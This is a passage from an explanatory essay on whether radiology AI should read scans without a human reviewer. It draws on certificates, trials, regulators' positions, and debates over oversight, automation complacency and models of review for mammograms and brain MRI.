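Despite its certificate, ChestLink cannot report alone in the United Kingdom, where a human must sign off every report, according to Nash and colleagues. In April 2025, *The Washington Post* described autonomous radiology AI as something that might still enter the American market, according to Medical Brief's summary. Sectra, a medical imaging systems company, bought Oxipit in 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* confirms that ChestLink still holds its certificate. It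 is unclear how many hospitals let ChestLink clear X-rays without a human reading them.

### Vara's certificate for breast screening

In September 2026, Vara announced the first certificate for breast AI that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. It covers organised screening programmes but not women with symptoms. At least one radiologist must read every mammogram that the software does not clear. A programme that now uses two readers per mammogram could therefore use none for those the software clears and only one for the rest.

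The company says about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so radiologists could be spared a great deal of reading. It attributes the certificate largely to a monitoring system, Autonomous-Triage Monitoring (ATMON), and less to the AI's accuracy. ATMON sets the threshold for each screening site and tracks changes in the mammography equipment, system faults, daily performance signals, the share of women called back and the cancer detection rate. If these signals go outside set limits, it returns the whole site to full reading by radiologists.

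This would deal with a failure like the one at the British site where a routine equipment upgrade tripled the AI's recall rate. ATMON could detect the upgrade or a sudden change in the share of mammograms cleared, and radiologists would take over until staff corrected the threshold.

A small fall in cancer detection is much harder to notice than a large one. An average site in PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, screened about 1,900 women a month. If such a site normally found 6 cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about six weeks to distinguish a fall by half from chance, and nearly three years for a fall by a tenth. Pooling data from many sites would be quicker, but would not reveal a problem at only one of them. Neither of Vara's announcements gives the limits at which ATMON acts, so outsiders cannot judge how many cancers the software might miss before radiologists take over.

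Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that Vara's main study, PRAIM, tested a different mode from the one the certificate covers. Radiologists read every mammogram in PRAIM, so its figures for leaving some unread are only estimates. Vara had an earlier certificate for using the software as an independent second reader, which is closer to what PRAIM tested.

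No screening programme appears to have announced that it has started using autonomous triage. Vara says that any introduction will follow national guidelines, and that programmes will not adopt it "tomorrow". More than half of Germany's national programme already uses Vara's software in other ways. Eisemann and colleagues describe how two radiologists in that programme read each mammogram independently, a rule that would presumably have to change before the programme could adopt autonomous triage.

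### A Spanish trial of unread mammograms

The AITIC trial in Córdoba came closer to testing autonomous triage. It included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and used ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software. Two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In a second method applied to the same mammograms, the software cleared those it rated low-risk and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The trial's registration, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, from the Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba, set the threshold for human reading at a score above 7.

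Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes an AI method that would have spared radiologists from reading about two-thirds of the mammograms. It also raised the cancer detection rate by 15% and the recall rate by nearly 15%. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

Each mammogram went through both methods, so differences between two groups of women cannot explain the result. The design also protected the participants, because two radiologists read even the mammograms that the software had cleared. The trial therefore did not test whether radiologists or women would behave differently if no radiologist read those mammograms.

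The 15% gain also combines the extra cancers radiologists found using the software's marks with any missed because the software cleared the mammogram. For example, if ordinary double reading finds 60 cancers and the AI method finds 69, the marks might have helped radiologists find 12 more while clearing mammograms caused 3 to be missed. Keeping the marks and reading every mammogram could then have found 72. A programme deciding whether to leave mammograms unread needs to know how many cancers are missed this way, including those that neither method found and that appeared before the next screening.

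Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the researchers as saying that programmes would need additional quality checks if radiologists left a large share of examinations unreviewed.

### Could software clear a brain scan?

The retina, chest and breast products each perform a narrow task whose results researchers can check. They leave positive or uncertain cases to a human, and only a normal or nearly normal result may end the investigation for now. In eye and breast screening, the patient also returns for another test after a year or two. Chest X-rays are not routinely repeated, so a patient with a missed abnormality depends on her doctor to keep investigating.

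Brain scans for dementia meet few of these conditions. Checking whether a woman's hippocampi are smaller than those of 95% of healthy women her age is a narrow task, but diagnosing Alzheimer's disease also requires considering her symptoms and other diseases. Researchers can check a retinal result within days, but the cause of mild memory loss may take years to establish.

A normal result would also rule out much less for the 72-year-old woman. Her hippocampi could still be normal in size early in the disease, and they shrink less than usual in one atypical form. Her doctor ordered the MRI partly to look for strokes, tumours and fluid build-up. Volumetry software that cleared the scan would leave these unchecked, as IDx-DR does with glaucoma, but the consequences would be worse.

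Memory clinics also have a much smaller proportion of healthy patients than screening programmes do. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer for about every 7,700 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal. If half of a memory clinic's patients had Alzheimer's and it used software with 90% sensitivity and specificity for the disease, one in ten of the patients tagged as normal would have it.

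Checking for the side effects of amyloid-removing drugs is a better-defined task, because expert readers can establish whether new bleeding or swelling is visible and patients have repeated scans. Icobrain aria's apparent sensitivity for bleeding, 87%, is about the same as IDx-DR's for retinopathy. But that miss rate is much harder to accept here. A patient whose retinopathy goes unnoticed usually has time for another test, whereas one with unnoticed brain swelling may receive another dose within weeks, so the next check could come too late.

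A negative amyloid PET scan may be the closest match. The reader decides whether amyloid is present, and researchers can check that decision against spinal fluid or, eventually, an autopsy. A neurologist would still see the patient and could order a blood test if the result did not fit the symptoms. A trial like AITIC could check the software's negative results against radiologists' readings before any scan went without a human reader.

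For now, regulators have authorised icobrain aria, the free-water program for Parkinson's disease and Centiloid measurement as aids to clinicians. According to Medical Brief, Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology told *The Washington Post* in April 2025 that a licensed physician must approve AI's findings in American radiology. That would include findings from the 72-year-old woman's MRI.

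## Should AI have the final word on a diagnosis?

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, wants to drop the rule that a physician must approve every result. On 25 March 2026, he told a business forum that hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he would let software read images such as mammograms first and have radiologists check only those it flags as abnormal. He asked other hospital chiefs why they should not press New York State to change its regulations. A change in state regulations would not be enough for mammograms, because federal law requires a physician to interpret them.

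Software with the final word could close a case after a normal result, as Katz proposes, or diagnose a disease that doctors then treat. Most people who argue for autonomous reading mean closing normal cases, but many objections concern diagnosing disease.

### Accuracy

Suppose a program reads one kind of image at least as accurately as the radiologists who check it, and the radiologists miss most of its mistakes and reject some of its correct answers. Checking then makes the results worse, and a hospital that wants the most accurate reading should stop doing it.

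David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same forum that his hospitals' breast-screening AI is "actually better than human beings". He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because breast cancer is rare. If 60 in 10,000 women have it, a program that labeled every mammogram normal would be wrong only 60 times in 10,000. His figure is hard to reconcile with the Swedish MASAI trial, where two radiologists read mammograms without AI and there were 17.6 interval cancers (those found between screenings) per 10,000 women. He may have counted only cancers that doctors found soon after the mammogram.

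Some evidence supports the claim that checking makes results worse. In several experiments, readers using AI missed cancers that they had found without it. But few studies have compared software alone with software plus a reviewer in ordinary care. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that people tend to fail because they are tired or distracted, and software because an image is unlike its training data. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can therefore still catch some of its mistakes. On a brain scan, she may also find a tumour that the software was not designed to detect.

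Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would "immediately result in patient harm and death". He would probably be right if a hospital let today's software read every kind of scan alone. His claim is much less convincing for the mammograms that software rates as lowest risk. In the Spanish AITIC trial, the method that left those mammograms to the software still found more cancers overall than ordinary double reading.

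### Scarce readers

Sandra Scott runs One Brooklyn Health, which treats many patients with little money or insurance. She told the forum that replacing radiologists with AI would be "a game-changer". The software would help a hospital like hers if it were better than a late reading or no reading at all, even if it were no better than a radiologist.

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 workforce census found that the United Kingdom had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed and forecast a shortfall of 39% by 2029. Healthcare in Europe reports that turnover among US radiologists rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022, and that about 19% of Europe's radiologists will retire within five years. Turnover is a poor measure of shortage because it includes radiologists who move to another hospital. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the number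 of US radiologists has grown since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace them.

Some patients are harmed while their scans wait. In *How California should watch medical AI*, Pouyan Golshani, who reads medical images and develops clinical software, describes opening outpatient scans left in the queue and finding unexpected appendicitis, hip fractures and bleeding in the brain. He says such cases are uncommon.

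Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which show serious disease. The software finds 45 of these the same day, while a radiologist would find 48 three weeks later. If the clinic could use only one, the better choice would depend on how much harm a three-week delay could do. But it could act on the software's results at once and still have the radiologist read every X-ray later and make the final decision. Of the 50 patients with serious disease, only the five the software missed would have to wait for her. The argument for relying on software alone is therefore much stronger where no radiologist is available than where radiologists are slow.

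Reordering the worklist can also reduce delays. SimonMed (2026), a US chain of imaging centres, says the average time to report an X-ray showing a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours after it began using AI to reorder its worklist. The company analysed more than 510,000 X-rays taken between 2022 and 2025. But X-rays without fractures were also reported faster. Moving some scans forward moves others back, so something besides reordering, such as extra staff, must have contributed.

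Katz also expects "major savings". Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, replied at a radiology conference in April that radiology staff account for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports. Dismissing all of them would save under $92 million, while the system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. This is a good reply to the claim about money, but it doesn't address the wait patients face for results.

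In dementia, most of the delay comes before a radiologist is involved. Kusoro, Roche and colleagues (2025) pooled earlier studies in *Time to Diagnosis in Dementia* and found an average of 3.5 years between first symptoms and diagnosis. Families may put forgetfulness down to age, and patients may then wait for a specialist. Reading the scan two weeks sooner would shorten the 3.5 years by about 1%.

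### Consistency

A program that scores images gives the same image the same score at nine in the morning and at midnight, though programs that draft text may word their answers differently each time. A hospital can run a new version on 10,000 old scans over a weekend, more than a radiologist could read in that time, and compare the results with the old version's.

An AI program reads scans the same way everywhere, so one flaw can affect every hospital that uses it. Suppose 500 radiologists each read 10,000 scans a year, and one of them always overlooks a type of small bleed that appears in 1 scan in 1,000. That radiologist misses 10 bleeds a year. If a program with the same weakness read all 5 million scans, it would miss 5,000. A patient who sought a second opinion at another hospital with the same program would get the same wrong answer.

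In a February 2026 letter to the FDA, RSNA warned that failures of radiology AI "may be silent". Staff can usually tell when a scanner is faulty because it stops working or produces visibly bad images, but they may not notice when software misses findings. RSNA wants hospitals as well as manufacturers to report performance problems directly to the FDA, partly because a manufacturer may not see how its product behaves alongside other companies' software.

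Defenders of autonomous reading can reply that a program is easier to correct, since one update would repair it everywhere, while retraining hundreds of radiologists would take years and work unevenly. But somebody has to discover the flaw first, and if radiologists no longer read the scans, the hospital would have to learn of it from patients who came back ill.

### Time for harder cases

Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, defended autonomous reading of chest X-rays in a debate at RSNA's 2025 meeting. Klenske (2025) reports his view that radiologists spend too much time on simple cases and too little on complex ones. Carey writes in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Jha compared the X-rays with blood tests, where a machine counts the white blood cells and no pathologist recounts them.

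Laboratories do check these machines in other ways, though. Staff regularly run samples with known values, and they examine blood under a microscope when a machine flags a sample as unusual. A radiology department could copy the first check by running X-rays with known answers through its software every morning. The comparison is also weaker because a white cell count is one number, while a chest X-ray can show dozens of abnormalities.

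Jha's opponent, Warren Gefter of Penn Medicine, argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to read chest X-rays alone. In an informal RSNA poll, 68.4% of respondents agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. The poll is weak evidence of who is right, because respondents chose to take part and radiologists have a stake in the answer.

Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford, speaking at the same session, said autonomous reading could happen once the software never reports false findings, performs consistently across all findings and has a clear legal framework. Human readers would fail the first condition. In the large chest X-ray study described earlier, raters noted a false finding in 9.7% of their ratings of radiologists' own reports. A fairer requirement would be that the software report no more false findings than the readers it replaces, and none that are more dangerous.

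Checking AI findings often creates work instead of saving it. In *Defining Role* (Zimmer, 2025), Bradley Erickson, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, says he reads each case as he always did and then also reads what the AI produces. In one case, he had to work out why the software had mistaken a nutrient canal (a normal channel for a blood vessel in bone) for a fracture. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) similarly told the US health department that AI often increases the demands on radiologists in the short term.

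These complaints could support Jha, since a hospital saves little radiologist time if the radiologist still has to read the whole image. The College instead wants Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, to pay for the extra work. Its members would benefit from these payments, just as companies would benefit from selling software that needs no radiologist.

### Information outside the image

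Diagnosis depends on symptoms, history and other tests as well as the image, so software that sees only the image cannot make the diagnosis. The American College of Radiology and RSNA sent the FDA a joint letter on autonomous software, reported in July 2020 (Oakes, *Radiologists to FDA*). They said the public must be assured that such software is as safe as the physicians it replaces, including in how it uses context and detects secondary findings (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*).

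Developers could give the software more information. The ACR itself imagines a system that reads a patient's earlier scans, notes, biopsy reports and laboratory results, then lists the possible causes of an unclear spot in the liver, with a likelihood for each. This would answer the objection that software has only the image to work from. But the system could also be misled by mistakes in the records, as GPT-5.4 was when a prompt contained the wrong diagnosis. It would also lack any information that nobody had asked the patient or her family about.

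The objection is much weaker for a limited result such as "no sign of cancer on this mammogram", which does not depend on how the woman feels. It is decisive for Alzheimer's disease under the International Working Group's definition, which requires symptoms as well as abnormal proteins.

### Responsibility and explanation

A patient harmed by a wrong result is owed an explanation and somebody to hold responsible. Software cannot be held responsible, so a person or organisation must be. They can take responsibility without a person reading every image. The head of a hospital laboratory is responsible for thousands of blood counts she has never seen, and the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for results that no doctor has checked.

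A result is harder to explain when no radiologist has read the image. If a woman develops cancer after a normal mammogram, a radiologist who read it can say what they saw and why it did not worry them, although radiologists cannot always explain their own oversights. If only software analyzed it, a radiologist could open the image later and say whether the cancer was visible, but might not be able to say why the software did not flag it.

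The professional societies have softened their position without accepting autonomous reading. In 2020, the two US societies told the FDA that autonomous software "should not be implemented at this time" and that the agency should wait before creating a way to authorise it. They wanted evidence from supervised use first. According to RSNA, a 2024 statement by five societies, including these two, suggests how to assess whether a tool is suitable for "possible autonomous function". AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* reports that the Australian and New Zealand college, another of the five, has since told its members to supervise AI closely.

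In October 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2025) told the White House that hospitals should deploy "hypothetical autonomous AI systems" only under the oversight of licensed, qualified clinicians, who should take responsibility for the results. In Europe, Oxipit had already held a certificate for such a system since 2022. "Oversight" could mean reading every scan or supervising the system as a whole. The ACR's draft practice parameter suggests the stricter meaning, because it advises against passing on AI results before a qualified user has added them to the report. The draft also makes practices and their users liable for the care they give with AI, according to the ACR. The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* reports that the ACR's council approved the parameter at its 2026 annual meeting.

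The College also plans to accredit radiology facilities that use AI. The programme will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027 and assess testing on local scans, staff training and continuous monitoring, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The College does not present this as preparation for autonomous reading, but a hospital would need such checks before it could safely let AI read scans without human review.

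### What patients want

In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) asked 518 US patients about using AI to read mammograms. Fewer than 5% accepted a reading by AI alone, while 71% preferred AI as a second reader after a radiologist.

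Other evidence is less direct. The ACR says patients seem wary of "an overly automated care experience", but this is the impression of a radiologists' organisation. Zimmer cites a 2025 poll by the research firm Civiqs in which Americans distrusted AI because they thought it inaccurate, open to misuse and poorly controlled. The poll was about AI in general, and some of the distrust came from using chatbots.

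These surveys are good evidence that most patients want a radiologist involved when that has no downside for them. But someone who prefers a radiologist to software may still prefer a diagnosis from software today to one from a radiologist in three weeks. Researchers should ask patients to choose between actual options, giving the waiting time and error rate of each.

Some ethicists think patients are entitled to a human judgement even if it is no more accurate than the AI's. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI diagnosis. Their reasons include that physicians help patients act on their own values and that AI can be biased and hard to understand. These reasons support giving patients a choice, but they do not justify requiring a human reading for patients who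 are content without one.

### False assurance

The arguments so far depend on reviewers actually checking the AI's findings. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in public services. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. In *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) similarly argue that hospitals should not rely on clinicians' alertness as the main protection against AI mistakes.

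People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone reviewing an accurate program's findings is also searching for something rare, because the program makes few errors. Matthew Barish, a radiologist at Northwell Health in New York, told Zimmer that radiologists start to over-rely on AI when it does its job very well.

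Suppose a hospital will accept at most 5 missed brain bleeds per 10,000 scans, and its software misses 12. The hospital assumes that radiologists will catch 9 of these, leaving 3, but they catch only 3, leaving 9. The hospital is then 4 over its limit while believing it is within it.

The hospital could wait for software that misses no more than 5 bleeds by itself. It could then meet its limit without relying on reviewers, which would strengthen the case for autonomous reading. Or it could have radiologists record their own findings before they see the AI's. If this helped them catch 8 of the 12 misses, 4 would remain, which is within the limit. The right remedy therefore depends on how many mistakes the software makes alone and whether the hospital can show that a better form of review works, not just on how weak the reviewers are.

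Green wants agencies to provide this kind of evidence before they use an algorithm, to show that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. A hospital should have to meet the same standard before it removes a reviewer, because showing that reviewers fail does not show that the software is safe without them.

Hospitals could also test reviewers while they work. Airport scanners sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, which keeps staff alert and measures how many weapons they find. A radiology department could occasionally insert a wrong AI finding and correct it before the report goes out. This would take time and need safeguards, but it would show the hospital how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

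### Between full review and none

*In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* (Hughes, 2026) distinguishes radiologists who review every result, those who supervise a system and step in when its performance drops, and those who see only the exceptions. Hughes compares the supervising radiologist to a senior doctor overseeing trainees. But senior doctors learn which trainees to trust by reading their work, so a radiologist who supervises software also needs to see some of its results.

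There are four main compromises between reviewing every AI result and reviewing none. Software could have the final word on normal results only. Hospitals could review results more closely the more uncertain they are and the more harm they could lead to. Patients or their doctors could ask for a human reading. Or radiologists could audit a sample of results after the software has issued them.

Scaling review to harm and uncertainty requires an estimate of what the reviewer would add. Review is worthwhile if:

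Chance the result is wrong × chance the reviewer corrects it × harm of the error > chance the result is right × chance the reviewer overturns it × harm of doing so + cost of the reading

Suppose software clears a mammogram and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong. A radiologist would correct 30% of such errors, each of which does $100,000 of harm, so review prevents an average of $15 of harm. Her reading costs $15, and she would also wrongly call back 1% of healthy women at $500 each, which adds an average of $5. Review therefore costs $20 to prevent $15 of harm, so it is not worthwhile.

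Suppose software finds no swelling on the brain scan of a patient taking lecanemab, with a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong. If an error would do as much harm as before and the radiologist corrects the same share of errors, review prevents $600 of harm on average. Even if the reading costs $100 and her wrong objections cost another $39, review is clearly worthwhile.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain. The software's confidence scores can also mislead, because it may give high scores to wrong findings in patients unlike those in its training data. A hospital that used only these scores to decide which findings to review would skip the review for some of the patients who most needed it.

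The compromises lead to different treatment in three cases:

| | Mammogram that software calls normal | Suspected ARIA in a treated patient | Unexpected brain shrinkage, no symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides normal results only | No radiologist reads it | A radiologist reads the scan | A radiologist checks the finding |
| Review scaled to harm and uncertainty | No reader, or one if the score is borderline | Full review before the next dose | Careful review, but no hurry |
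| Review on request | A radiologist reads it if the woman asks | Depends on the patient or neurologist asking | Often requested only after the person has seen the result |
| Audit of samples | Usually unread | Usually unread before the next dose | Usually unread |

#### A normal mammogram

Letting software decide normal results suits this case best, because the task is narrow and the woman will return for another screening. A system that lets patients request a radiologist might save little work, because nearly all the patients in Ozcan's survey would ask for one if they acted on their preferences. But almost no women would ask if they did not know that software had read their mammograms, and Barish told Zimmer that Northwell is still deciding how to tell patients about AI.

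A random audit would also reveal little. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists found one cancer for about every 7,700 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 of these mammograms would have an 88% chance of containing no such cancer. Following the women for two years and examining the earlier mammograms of those who developed cancer would reveal more.

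AI gives some mammograms a high risk score although no abnormality is visible. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster, but this jury is out* (2026) describes a review led by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, which cites a study of women who later had interval cancers. AI had given 39.4% of these women its highest risk scores on the mammogram just before their diagnosis. According to the review, it is not yet clear what clinicians should do with such a score. A radiologist who sees nothing may call the mammogram normal and so override a correct warning. A screening programme would need to decide in advance whether women with a high score but no visible abnormality should have another test, such as an MRI.

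#### Suspected ARIA

A patient taking lecanemab has a new headache, and the software marks possible swelling on her MRI. A radiologist should read the scan before her next infusion, because either a missed case or a false alarm could harm her. An audit weeks later would be too late to protect her, though it could reveal a fault that endangers other patients.

If the software were allowed to decide normal results, no one would read this patient's scan when the software marked nothing. That would be dangerous because icobrain aria apparently misses about 13 in 100 patients with bleeding, and her headache makes a side effect more likely than at a routine check. The neurologist could request a reading, but the patient's safety should not depend on someone remembering to ask.

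The hospital could still let the software postpone the infusion automatically when it marks an image, until a radiologist has looked, but never let it authorise an infusion because the result is clear. A delay of a day or two would usually do little harm, and a person would still make the final decision.

#### Brain shrinkage in someone without symptoms

A 62-year-old man with headaches but no memory problems has a brain MRI, and volumetry software flags his hippocampal volume as being at the 3rd percentile. The flag could easily be a false alarm, and even a correct measurement would not show that he will develop dementia. A radiologist has time to check the outlines the software drew, compare any earlier scan and decide whether the finding belongs in the report. If the result goes straight into his online record, a right to request review comes too late to spare him the worry. Auditing a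 sample of results could confirm that the outlines were accurate, but learning which of the flagged people developed dementia would take years.

In their 2020 letter, the American College of Radiology and RSNA made an exception for software that detects unsuspected chronic diseases on scans taken for other reasons. According to Ridley, they gave emphysema, fatty liver and osteoporosis as examples and wanted the software to send such findings directly to the patient's care team. They argued that radiologists often notice these diseases but that the findings are overlooked in their reports.

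Osteoporosis fits this exception because a doctor can confirm it with a bone density scan and offer treatment. Shrunken hippocampi in a man with normal memory do not fit it, because as of 2024 there was no approved treatment for Alzheimer's disease without symptoms. Before deciding who should check the software's finding, the hospital should ask whether to run volumetry at all on a scan ordered for headaches.
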